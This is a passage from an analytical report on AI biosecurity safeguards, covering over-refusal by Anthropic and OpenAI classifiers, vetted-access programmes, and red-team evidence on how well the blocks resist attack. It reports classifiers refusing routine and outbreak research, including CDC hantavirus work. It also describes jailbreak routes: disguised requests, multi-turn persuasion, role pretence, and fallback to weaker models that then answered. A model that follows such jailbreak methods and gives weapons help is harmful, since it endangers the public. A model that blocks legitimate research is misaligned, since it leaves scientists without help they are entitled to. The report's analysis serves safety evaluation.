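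gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open classifier, writes out its reasoning, so LatchBio could see where it went wrong. It recognised that the malaria gene drive was defensive. But LatchBio's rules permitted defensive work only if it gave no meaningful help towards a weapon, and the classifier decided that a specific engineering design would give such help. LatchBio treats this as an error, though it is also a fairly natural reading of the rule. Clearer rules might have prevented it, and Anthropic relied on the same idea in August when it wrote detailed exceptions into its constitution.

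The test has limited relevance to the large companies' systems. Many of the open classifiers cover general harms and were not trained specifically on biology. They checked only the request, while Anthropic and OpenAI also check answers. Some of the open classifiers also handled long gene sequences poorly, and WildGuard sometimes produced repetitive nonsense instead of a classification.

However, LatchBio reports a similar pattern in an earlier test of complete commercial systems. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine scientific requests more often than red-team requests with hidden risks. The red-team tasks were deliberately difficult because they disguised the danger, while a legitimate researcher has no reason to avoid the word "Ebola". A classifier that relies on names will therefore block people who describe their work honestly more often than people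 who disguise it.

### Outbreak work and OpenAI's reluctance to refuse

The most worrying reported case comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation in July 2026, as described by Digital Trends. The investigation found that Claude's restrictions had interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during an outbreak of hantavirus, a group of viruses carried mainly by rodents.

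This may have happened before Fable 5 launched. Bloomberg Government's *CDC Takes Back Seat as Hantavirus Tests US Health Response* (2026) covers a deadly hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May, a month before the launch. If the CDC researchers were working on that outbreak, they ran into an older model's safeguards, which Anthropic considered narrow.

An anonymous forum post from around that time, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, makes this more plausible. The user, pell, asked Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The safety filters paused the chat and gave pell the option to continue it with Sonnet 4, an older model.

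Digital Trends does not specify how long the interference lasted or whether it delayed the CDC's response. Bloomberg Government reports that experts found the agency unusually quiet during the cruise ship outbreak, but doesn't connect this to AI. The case is evidence that safeguards can obstruct outbreak work, though not that anyone became ill as a result. It also weakens the argument that a mistaken block wastes only a few minutes. Outbreak researchers are often in a hurry, and their questions about a dangerous pathogen can look much like an attacker's. A government laboratory is relatively easy to identify, so vetted access could probably have prevented this problem.

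OpenAI's executives reportedly gave more weight to this kind of harm. According to the same investigation, they did not want their models to refuse too many biology questions, because people in public health and drug discovery depend on the answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that executives told staff the models shouldn't say "no" too often. Both articles summarise the Journal's reporting, so neither independently confirms the other.

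The executives' reason is serious, but it also suits a company that wants customers to keep using its product. It is unclear from the reporting how much each motive mattered. In OpenAI's own published test, GPT-6 Astra rarely refused harmless biology requests, which is consistent with a preference for fewer refusals. That doesn't show that OpenAI is better than Anthropic at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, because a company can also achieve a low refusal rate by letting more dangerous requests through. The Journal also reported that some ChatGPT users had received dangerous answers.

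### What an 85% cut leaves unknown

Anthropic's August update has the same problem. The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks, not how many harmful requests the classifier misses. If the launch classifier stopped 100,000 biology requests in a week, including 20 harmful ones, the new one would stop 15,000 after an 85% cut. Anthropic would report the same 85% whether those included all 20 harmful requests or only 10.

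Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate for either version. It made a similar claim about Fable 5.2, whose safeguards it considers as robust as Fable 5.1's. Anthropic could provide much better evidence by running both versions of a classifier on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publishing the share each caught. It could do this without revealing the requests.

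The August update probably added little risk. The requests it unblocked were mainly about everyday health, education and clinical care, where Fable 5 probably gives an attacker little beyond what textbooks and weaker models already offer. Anthropic also retrained the classifier instead of only moving its cut-off, so the classifier could block fewer harmless requests without missing more dangerous ones.

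Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. At launch, disguising a request as a clinical or classroom question would have achieved little, because the classifier blocked most of those questions too. After August, such a disguise had a better chance of working. How much better depends on how well the new classifier recognises dangerous requests phrased in harmless language, which a count of fallbacks can't measure.

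## Selling less restricted models to vetted scientists

Even a better classifier can't tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question, because its only evidence is the conversation. Trusted access programmes also use evidence such as where people work and who supervises them, and relax the block for those who pass vetting.

These programmes also solve a commercial problem. The blocks hinder drug developers and biologists the most, and Anthropic and OpenAI both want them as customers. Vetting lets a company sell these scientists its strongest help with biology without offering it to everyone.

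### What a drug company would be buying

Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, called life sciences "a big investment area" in Tech.co's *Anthropic Targets Life Sciences Sector with New Claude Tool*. The company has since released research software, Claude Science, added the chief executive of Novartis to its board and reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for a startup, Coefficient Bio, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme*.

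Despite the blocks, Anthropic can still sell Claude to life science companies for work that doesn't require the model to design molecules. In Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*, one customer praises Claude for automating documents in drug development, and the software company Schrödinger reports working up to ten times faster on some coding projects.

Molecular design is where a block costs more. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in the body, and the first step is often to design a molecule that binds tightly to it. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders for 12 targets and sent the designs to two outside organisations for laboratory testing. Nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that is typical in protein design. A laboratory that wanted 20 working binders would need to test roughly this many designs:

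```
at a 50% hit rate:   20 ÷ 0.50 = 40
at a 15% hit rate:   20 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 133
at a 10% hit rate:   20 ÷ 0.10 = 200
```

A binder still needs much more development before it can become a drug, and Anthropic was reporting on its own product. But a saving of that size would matter to a company that designs proteins.

Much of the value seems to come from lifting the safeguards rather than from the larger model. On a later test of binder design, Anthropic reported 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, only slightly above the 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Anyone can use Opus 5.5, but the public version routes dual-use biology requests to the older Opus 5.

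### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic promised a biology programme when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It originally planned to let selected researchers use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Twelve weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government.

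Other biologists had to keep using Opus. Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and nonprofit scientists around the world, but limited the biologists and chemists among them to its Opus models.

The programme first gave life science professionals Mythos 5.1 and now offers them Mythos 5.2, with safeguards designed for professional research and development. All other safeguards stay on, so a participant who also wants to write software exploits, for example, has to apply separately to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's announcement does not list the biology requests that remain blocked.

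Anthropic grants standard use to a team for a year and high-risk use to a single project for six months. The shorter term limits the damage from a mistaken approval, but a two-year high-risk project would need at least four approvals, and its scientists could not be sure at the start of getting them all.

Instead of the block, Anthropic relies partly on records, and by default it retains data from Mythos models for 30 days. A drug company may dislike this, since its prompts could describe molecules it has not yet patented. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, cybersecurity customers who already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it. In its description of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic extends that exception to eligible cyber customers for now and does not mention life scientists.

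Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 for each million tokens that a customer sends and $40 for each million that the model writes. A project that fed in 5 million tokens of papers and data and got 500,000 tokens back would cost $60. The same work would have cost $75 at the standard rates for Fable 5.1, which anyone could use, so Anthropic does not seem to be charging approved scientists extra to pay for the vetting.

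### OpenAI's separate routes

OpenAI has several programmes that offer less restricted models to vetted scientists. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". That programme is for select institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI's other programmes differ in which model they offer and how much vetting they require.

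The broadest programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, covers OpenAI's ordinary models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for their organisation. The research must fit the organisation's mission. Permitted uses range from vaccine development and genomics to supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means investigating a company before investing in it.

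Much of the burden then falls on the customer. Among other things, it must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees how staff use the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and the customer agrees to cover third-party claims arising from use that breaches the terms.

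These commitments are mostly the customer's own declarations on an application form. OpenAI can ask for documents before and after approval, but the terms do not require it to inspect anything. False answers breach the contract, which should deter a company with a reputation to protect more than someone planning mass murder.

GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of models that OpenAI built for biology. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among its early customers. OpenAI launched the first model in April for US businesses only, and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Applicants must show that their research has a clear public benefit, that they have controls against misuse, and that they can restrict the model to approved users.

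GPT-Rosalind, the specialist model, beat OpenAI's general GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 research tasks in LABBench2. OpenAI also tested it on an unpublished RNA task from Dyno Therapeutics that Anthropic uses to assess the risk of novel weapons. The best of ten GPT-Rosalind submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting scores and around the 84th at designing sequences. Anthropic reported average results for Mythos 5.1 rather than the best of ten, so the two companies' figures can't be used to rank the models. OpenAI published its result in a product launch as evidence that the model would be useful to scientists. Anthropic treats the same skill as a possible warning sign, and both readings are reasonable.

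OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to GPT-Rosalind. The Discovery tier uses an older model, Rosalind 5.5, and covers everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery customers need another review to move up to the Research tier.

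OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, although Research offers the stronger model. This makes sense if the company checks Research customers more thoroughly before giving them access, and so sees less need to monitor them afterwards. But a bad actor who passed that review would get the stronger model with less monitoring.

The last programme, Rosalind Biodefense, is for people building protection against disease outbreaks and attacks. OpenAI pays for their access to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Fourth Eon Biosecurity among the first participants. The company screens DNA orders by predicting what a sequence does, to catch dangerous designs that are not on any list. OpenAI also extended access to selected US government and allied bodies with public health or biodefence missions, and to CEPI, an international coalition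 that works on vaccines against epidemics. Such access could spare a public health agency the kind of refusals that reportedly hampered CDC researchers during the hantavirus outbreak.

### How the programmes compare

| | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Life science professionals, after vetting | Organisations with a biology research purpose | Enterprise and Business customers, and US university labs | Developers of defensive tools |
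| Countries | US organisations only in September 2026, with expansion planned | No country limit in the published terms | Worldwide, but the academic plan is US only | Worldwide |
| What approval unlocks | Mythos with safeguards for professional biology | Ordinary models for approved biology work | Specialist models, with the strongest in the Research tier | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind |
| Duration | A year for a team, or six months for a high-risk project | No fixed term, and OpenAI can end access | No fixed term given | No fixed term given |
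| Monitoring | 30-day records by default | Customer oversees use and reports misuse within 24 hours | Stricter for Discovery than for Research | No separate rules given |
| Price | From $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens | No separate fee in the terms | Published rates since 5 October 2026, with complimentary seats for approved academic labs | OpenAI pays |

Google DeepMind also runs a trusted access programme, according to The Irish Times. It is hard to compare with the others without knowing who qualifies or which restrictions it lifts.

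Anthropic relies more on short-term approvals and its own records, while OpenAI's terms put more emphasis on the customer's duty to police its staff. OpenAI also offers more ways to get access than Anthropic, which has one programme for biology that started with a small group of US organisations.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

The strongest argument for vetting is that it greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse the help. Suppose that 100 million people use a public model and one in a million of them would try to make a biological weapon. A company could instead give the unrestricted version to 50,000 approved scientists:

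```
public release:      100,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 100 would-be attackers
vetted scientists:        50,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.05
```

An expected number of 0.05 means a chance of about one in 20 that the approved group includes even one attacker.

The figures are invented, and they omit two factors that weaken the case for vetting. Approved scientists have training and a laboratory, so one attacker among them could do much more harm than an average member of the public. Attackers also have a reason to seek approval, which could make them more common among applicants than in the general population. Vetting has to screen out enough attackers to outweigh both factors.

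Insiders are a serious concern in biology because the same skills that qualify someone for access could be used in an attack. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He would probably have passed any check of where he worked and his professional reason for wanting access.

Monitoring is also harder inside an approved laboratory. A detailed question about growing a dangerous virus stands out on the public version of a model but is routine in a virology group, so a reviewer would need to know the group's projects to notice a question unrelated to them. This is easier when approval covers a single project rather than a whole team, because reviewers can check questions against the project's description.

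OpenAI's 24-hour rule has a similar limit, because the 24 hours begin only when the customer suspects something. The customer's promise to cover third-party claims would be worth little after a large attack, since no biotech startup could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The promise is more useful for making managers take the other rules seriously.

Someone who steals an approved scientist's login can get access without being vetted. OpenAI forbids customers to share credentials or to build GPT-Rosalind into products for outsiders. It also advises large organisations to switch the model off by default and turn it on only for a particular group. Administrators can still let in the wrong people by mistake, because OpenAI warns that when a user has several roles, one role can grant access that another has switched off. A university with thousands of accounts could easily overlook this.

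The hardest applicants to screen out are those whose organisation is itself part of a weapons programme. Anthropic worries about state weapons programmes, and a state could run a real company with real scientists and a plausible vaccine project, which would pass checks on identity and affiliation. Restricting access by country is a crude defence, but it may work better than those checks.

### Who is left out

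Country limits also exclude many people who pose no threat. In September, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to admit more domestic and international partners. Until it is admitted, a vaccine institute in Kenya or Brazil has to use a weaker model for the same research, and its chances of admission may depend partly on its country's relations with Washington. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is open worldwide, but only US university labs can use the academic plan, which includes free seats. University labs elsewhere need a business agreement.

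Even the US academic plan has limits. The head of the lab has to apply, approval does not extend to the rest of the university, and the plan excludes the API, so the lab can't build the model into its own software.

Independent researchers may not qualify at all, because OpenAI requires an organisation with a mission, someone with authority to sign for it and a person responsible for insider threats. A retired virologist or a community laboratory may have none of these. A startup with four employees could make one of them responsible for insider threats, but that person would have to monitor themselves as well as their three colleagues.

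Requiring an institutional affiliation is partly justified, because an institution's biosafety committee and personnel checks do some of the vetting the AI company would otherwise have to do. Scientists without an institution have not been through either. But the requirement also makes access easier for wealthy institutions. Large drug companies have compliance departments that can complete the forms in an afternoon, and they already have other advantages over small laboratories.

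Some partial remedies exist. Anyone can use OpenAI's research plugin, which connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. Anthropic planned for 10,000 seats at the start of its subscription plan for scientists, which shows that a company can verify the heads of academic labs in large numbers. Checking that someone runs a real lab is much easier than judging whether a virology project is safe, and it might be enough for moderately sensitive work.

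### What vetting costs, and who checks it

Neither company's programme pages give the cost of review, but a rough calculation suggests that it is manageable. If each application took five hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour, reviewing 5,000 organisations would cost $2.5 million. Approving projects individually would take more time per customer. If approvals lasted six months, a drug company with 40 high-risk projects would need 80 reviews a year, or 400 hours of specialist time.

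For most applicants, delay probably matters more than money. OpenAI verifies an institution and reviews its intended use, and an owner or administrator must separately accept the terms and activate the model. API access can need its own approval. Anthropic called its programme one of its "highest priorities" in *Claude accelerates protein design*, but took about three months to enrol anyone. Even a few weeks would be too long in an outbreak, so public health laboratories would benefit from getting approval before they need it.

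A company that reviews applications by hand also has a commercial reason to start with the largest customers. The fee from a multinational drug company would cover a $500 review many times over, but a lab with free seats would bring in no revenue to cover it.

Anthropic has another conflict of interest because it does its own biological research. It has built a lab in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Kauderer-Abrams said in June that it would do preclinical work on diseases that drug companies find financially unattractive. Anthropic says it is not "competing with pharma and biotech companies", and Deutscher (2026) suggests in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that Anthropic may plan to license its discoveries to those companies. Even so, applicants may have to describe unpublished research to a company that works in the same field and decides whether they can use its best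 model. There is no sign that Anthropic has abused this position, but a firewall between its reviewers and its drug researchers would be a sensible precaution.

It is difficult to judge how well any of this works. On their programme pages, both companies name some customers but do not give the number of applicants, approvals or rejections, or how long a decision takes. Nor do they mention any outside audit of the vetting. Decisions about whom to trust are at least as subjective as the risk findings that MCNAIR calls for outsiders to verify.

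The companies could audit their vetting without exposing any customer's research. They could hire outsiders to submit fake applications, some from convincing front companies and some from small but genuine laboratories, and publish how many of each they approved. Companies already pay red-teamers to attack their classifiers, and people may try to get past vetting too.

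## How well the blocks resist attack

There is much better evidence about how well the classifiers work than about how well vetting works, because red-teamers have spent thousands of hours attacking the classifiers. Anthropic's tests suggest that its newer classifiers are hard to defeat across a whole subject, but experts have got past at least one of them. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

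### How Anthropic scores an attack

Anthropic's red-teamers try to get the protected model to answer a fixed set of forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues used ten questions in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues used eight in 2026. The questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results are not specific to biology.

An answer counts as harmful only if it contains enough detail, because a model that has stopped refusing may still be vague. The researchers put each question to a model without safeguards. A language model then uses those answers to list the details a useful answer would contain, and checks the answer the red-teamer obtained against that list. If the unprotected model scores 12 points, an answer with at least 6 counts as harmful. This method measures detail better than accuracy, since an answer could include every expected item and still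 contain a mistake that would ruin the work.

Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious failure if it gets harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions. They divide the number of serious failures by the number of attempts, because some systems faced many more attempts than others. They leave out attempts by people whose requests the classifier rarely refused, since those people may not have been red-teaming.

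### Why a universal jailbreak matters more than one leaked answer

Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would need reliable, detailed help with almost every step of making a weapon. Novices can't easily check whether an answer is right, and a single missing step can stop them. A universal jailbreak would provide all of this help because it effectively removes the model's safeguards.

Suppose a project depends on getting answers to 20 forbidden questions, and the attacker gets one try at each:

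```
a trick that works on half of questions:     0.50^20 ≈ 1 in a million
a jailbreak that works on 95% of questions:  0.95^20 ≈ 36%
```

Real attackers could try again or find some of the answers elsewhere, so both chances would be higher in practice. The gap would still be large for someone who needed help with most of the steps. But a single leak might be enough for an expert who needs only one or two answers, and a test that counts only universal jailbreaks would not record that leak.

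### The 2025 bounty

No participant in Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme got harmful answers to all ten questions. When the researchers counted only answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's, nobody got more than six.

Success on six out of ten questions would count as a universal jailbreak under the definition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which requires a majority, but not under Sharma and colleagues' definition, which requires the "vast majority". Participants did extract some harmful information, so the result shows only that the prototype was hard to defeat completely.

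The more practical Haiku version blocked over 95% of automated attacks, including some of a kind it had not seen in training, whereas the model without classifiers refused only 14%. A 5% failure rate is still high against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time, though that success might answer only one question.

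### Four classifier designs compared

Cunningham and colleagues then tested four designs in similar bounty programmes. The last column of the table gives a standard 95% interval calculated from their counts, which is the range of underlying failure rates reasonably compatible with each result.

| Design | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
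| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final design had the lowest rate, about a quarter of the first design's. But that rate depends on a single failure, and one more would have doubled it. A simple check is to ask how many failures the final design would have had if it were no better than the first:

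```
13 ÷ 695,000 × 198,000 ≈ 3.7 expected failures
```

At the first design's rate, 3.7 failures would be expected, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The final design is probably better than the first, but the evidence is weaker than the fourfold difference suggests. There is almost no evidence that it resists attack better than the two middle designs, because at their rate one failure or none would happen about half the time.

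The time needed to find an attack is also hard to interpret. Four of the 13 attacks on the first design answered all eight questions, and red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. One attack on the exchange classifier also answered all eight, after 100 hours. Participants found no attack on either of the later designs that answered all eight in enough detail. The only serious failure of the final design took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that every other design had its first failure sooner. However, the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery, even if the two systems are equally strong.

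The number of attempts is also a rough measure of effort. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final design in roughly 1,700 hours, or nearly two a minute. Many of these must have been small variations on the same idea or generated by a program, so they were not all independent tests, and the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals in the table.

Before testing the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the contest's eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants sample questions with the scoring lists. These changes should mostly have helped the attackers, so the newer designs may be better than the table suggests. But Anthropic also stopped deducting attempts from a credit balance. Participants may therefore have tried more often, which would lower the number of failures per thousand attempts even if the classifier were no stronger.

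### What the bounty missed

Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak that got every question answered under the two-stage design. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The five failures in the table therefore reflect only what one group of attackers found.

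The paper does not describe a similar expert effort against the final design. That design's better record could mean that it is stronger, or that fewer experts with the right tools attacked it. The paper also does not give the results of separate tests of Anthropic's system by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In February 2026, a month after the paper, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Long discovery times are less reassuring when the search is automated, because a program can keep working overnight. The program may still need many attempts, which would give the company a chance to notice. Bounty participants could make thousands of suspicious requests without losing access, but an ordinary customer who did so would risk a ban.

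### Jailbreaks that make the model less capable

Some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. To get past a classifier, an attacker may have the model read a disguised request and disguise its answer. This extra work can interfere with the model's reasoning.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally scored 74.2%. One type of attack reduced this to 32.3%, and another to 49%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A simple correction for guessing estimates the share of questions that the model could actually answer:

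```
no attack:      (74.2 − 25) ÷ 75 ≈ 66%
first attack:   (32.3 − 25) ÷ 75 ≈ 10%
second attack:  (49.0 − 25) ÷ 75 ≈ 32%
```

The first attack removed most of the model's ability on the test, and the second removed about half. A novice who relied on the model after either attack would get many wrong answers and have trouble telling which ones were wrong.

A company can't rely on this effect, though. The two attacks reduced the model's ability by very different amounts, which suggests that an attacker could look for a third that reduces it less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. AISI reports that models attacked with its universal jailbreaks give forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. And as models improve, one that has lost half its ability may still be more useful than an older model that has lost none.

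### Tests by government institutes

AISI's researchers pose as attackers and try to get answers that violate a company's policies. In two tests on models released six months apart, the effort needed for a universal biology jailbreak rose about fortyfold. An expert jailbroke the first model in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Once jailbroken, the models complied with 98% and 89% of the harmful requests, respectively.

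AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Seven hours is an obstacle, but for a skilled attacker it is one long working day. The 10-minute result also shows that the time needed to discover an attack protects a system only until someone publishes the attack. After that, the company has to fix the weakness before other people copy the method. For this reason, OpenAI retests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

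The improvement was uneven. AISI needed 30 minutes to find a universal biology jailbreak for one recent model and more than ten times as long for another company's recent model. Within a single model, the biology safeguards took five hours to break, while those for another category took 10 minutes. AISI does not name the companies, which makes it harder to judge a particular product.

AISI found no strong evidence that more capable models are harder to attack. In data from a public contest covering many kinds of harmful request, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences. If that is right, companies with weak blocks could improve them considerably without waiting for more capable models.

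OpenAI says AISI began testing the company's biology safeguards in May 2025, including those on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that the work continues beyond individual launches. OpenAI says its work with CAISI concerns the security of AI agents, so the main public evidence on biology from government institutes comes from AISI.

Based on its own tests and outside red-teaming, OpenAI claims that Astra is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. This comparison doesn't show how many hours an expert would now need to get past its blocks. The company also ran a bounty for GPT-5.5 in 2026. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), it offered $25,000 for one prompt that could get answers to five biosafety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. This is a hard test for an attacker, and it doesn't seem to reward someone who leads the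 model towards an answer over a long conversation.

### Cisco and the five-turn claim

Cisco, a networking and security company, used gradual persuasion in tests that the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026. According to Digital Trends, Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation and obtained potentially dangerous answers about biology. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

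Cisco's five turns and the 30 hours in Anthropic's bounty measure different things. Cisco's claim is about getting potentially dangerous answers, while Anthropic's figure is for finding one attack that gets detailed answers to most of a fixed set of questions. The news accounts don't mention a comparison with an unprotected model or how many of Cisco's conversations failed.

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports the five-turn claim alongside success rates of 8% to 88%. Those rates come from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a broader study that is not mainly about biology. It tested 15 models with requests that ranged from hate speech and profanity to violence. It gives no separate rate for biological weapons, so the 88% figure can't be read as the chance of getting help with one.

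The study is more useful as evidence that a model's resistance to a single prompt doesn't predict its resistance to a conversation.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with one prompt | Attacks that succeeded over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |

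Three Amazon models, however, failed less often in conversations than on single prompts, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode halved its failure rate in conversations, so two customers of the same company could get very different protection depending on that setting.

Conley and Chang warn that their results describe the underlying models, not finished products with content filters. Anthropic runs weapons classifiers on requests from software developers as well as on its own apps, so the classifiers may have been active during some of the Claude tests. The study doesn't separate the classifiers' effect from the model's own refusals. It also counts each successful attack separately, so even a high success rate doesn't mean Cisco found a universal jailbreak.

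### The transcripts that experts gave to The New York Times

The New York Times article *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) draws on more than a dozen conversations that biosecurity experts shared with the newspaper, in which chatbots discussed how to obtain, modify or spread biological agents. The article describes several of the conversations but withholds the most sensitive details.

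David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested an unreleased chatbot for its maker in the summer of 2025. The chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and suggested a way to release it, including steps he had not thought to ask about. The company then added some safeguards, but Relman thought they were not enough. Google's Deep Research gave another scientist, who asked to remain anonymous, 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He said the instructions contained errors but could still have helped an attacker significantly.

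Kevin Esvelt shared his conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He sometimes pretended to be a crime writer or an ethicist, but more often he asked as a scientist interested in virology. In one case, ChatGPT refused to model how biological material would spread through the air, but then modelled how pollen would spread over a city. When the newspaper tried a standard jailbreak, ChatGPT discussed details of a lethal virus.

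The companies replied that none of the conversations gave enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible text from "what they'd need to act". Google's experts judged that Esvelt's Gemini conversations contained only public, harmless information. The company said its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol, but the newspaper noted that a recent report ranked Google's latest model below its main rivals at refusing high-risk biology prompts.

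The companies have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some outside experts partly agreed with them about novices. The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus and compared the task to rebuilding a Swiss watch. He was more worried about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, since they often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus.

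That fits the difference between a leak and a universal jailbreak. An expert can recognise a useful answer among several bad ones and may not need many more. A novice who received the same transcript would have to trust all of it. The conversations are also a selection of the most alarming material, and the article does not give the number of attempts that produced nothing of interest, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

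### Whether the tests contradict each other

The tests used different questions and often faced different safeguards.

| Test | Questions | What counted as success | What the attackers faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Eight set questions on weapons | Detailed answers to more than five | Anthropic's classifiers for a narrow range of weapons help |
| AISI | Biology requests that violate company policy | One method that works on most requests | Safeguards of leading companies, unnamed |
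| Conley and Chang | Many kinds of harm | One attack achieving its aim | Underlying models, not finished products |
| Cisco, as the Wall Street Journal reported | Biological weapons | Potentially dangerous answers within five turns | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |
| The New York Times | Experts' own questions | Experts found the answers alarming | A mixture of public, older and unreleased models |

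AISI's results challenge Anthropic's most directly, because the institute also looked for universal jailbreaks and tested whether they worked on biology. But the hours it reports for finding jailbreaks are for unnamed models from 2025 or earlier, and the final design in Cunningham and colleagues' paper was still in a trial at the end of 2025. The other tests mostly show that individual worrying answers are fairly easy to get, which Anthropic's bounty results do not rule out.

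Some of the alarming answers may not have been classifier failures. Anthropic's early classifiers covered a narrow range of weapons help, and a question about crop disease or the spread of pollen might have fallen outside their rules. A stronger classifier would not have blocked such a question unless Anthropic had also widened the rules, which would block more legitimate research. Esvelt accepts that tradeoff and wants companies to restrict more biological information to approved users.

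One of his examples also shows that a successful block can achieve little. After he raised a particular threat to agriculture, Anthropic changed Claude's filters so that Claude would refuse to discuss it. When the journalists asked about the same microbe, Claude refused and suggested continuing with an older version, which then described the conditions in which the microbe would do the most damage to a major crop. Sanderford said the switch was intentional because older models are less likely to provide harmful information, which may be true on average but wasn't in this case.

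## What monitoring of real users has caught

Companies learn what real customers try to do mainly by monitoring accounts. Red-team results don't show this, because red-teamers attack the blocks on purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by its threat intelligence team, describes five cases of worrying biological research. Two months earlier, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons.

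### What monitoring adds to blocking

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a safety system can miss a large project if someone divides it into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. A reviewer who can see the whole account, rather than a single conversation, might recognize that the tasks belong to one project.

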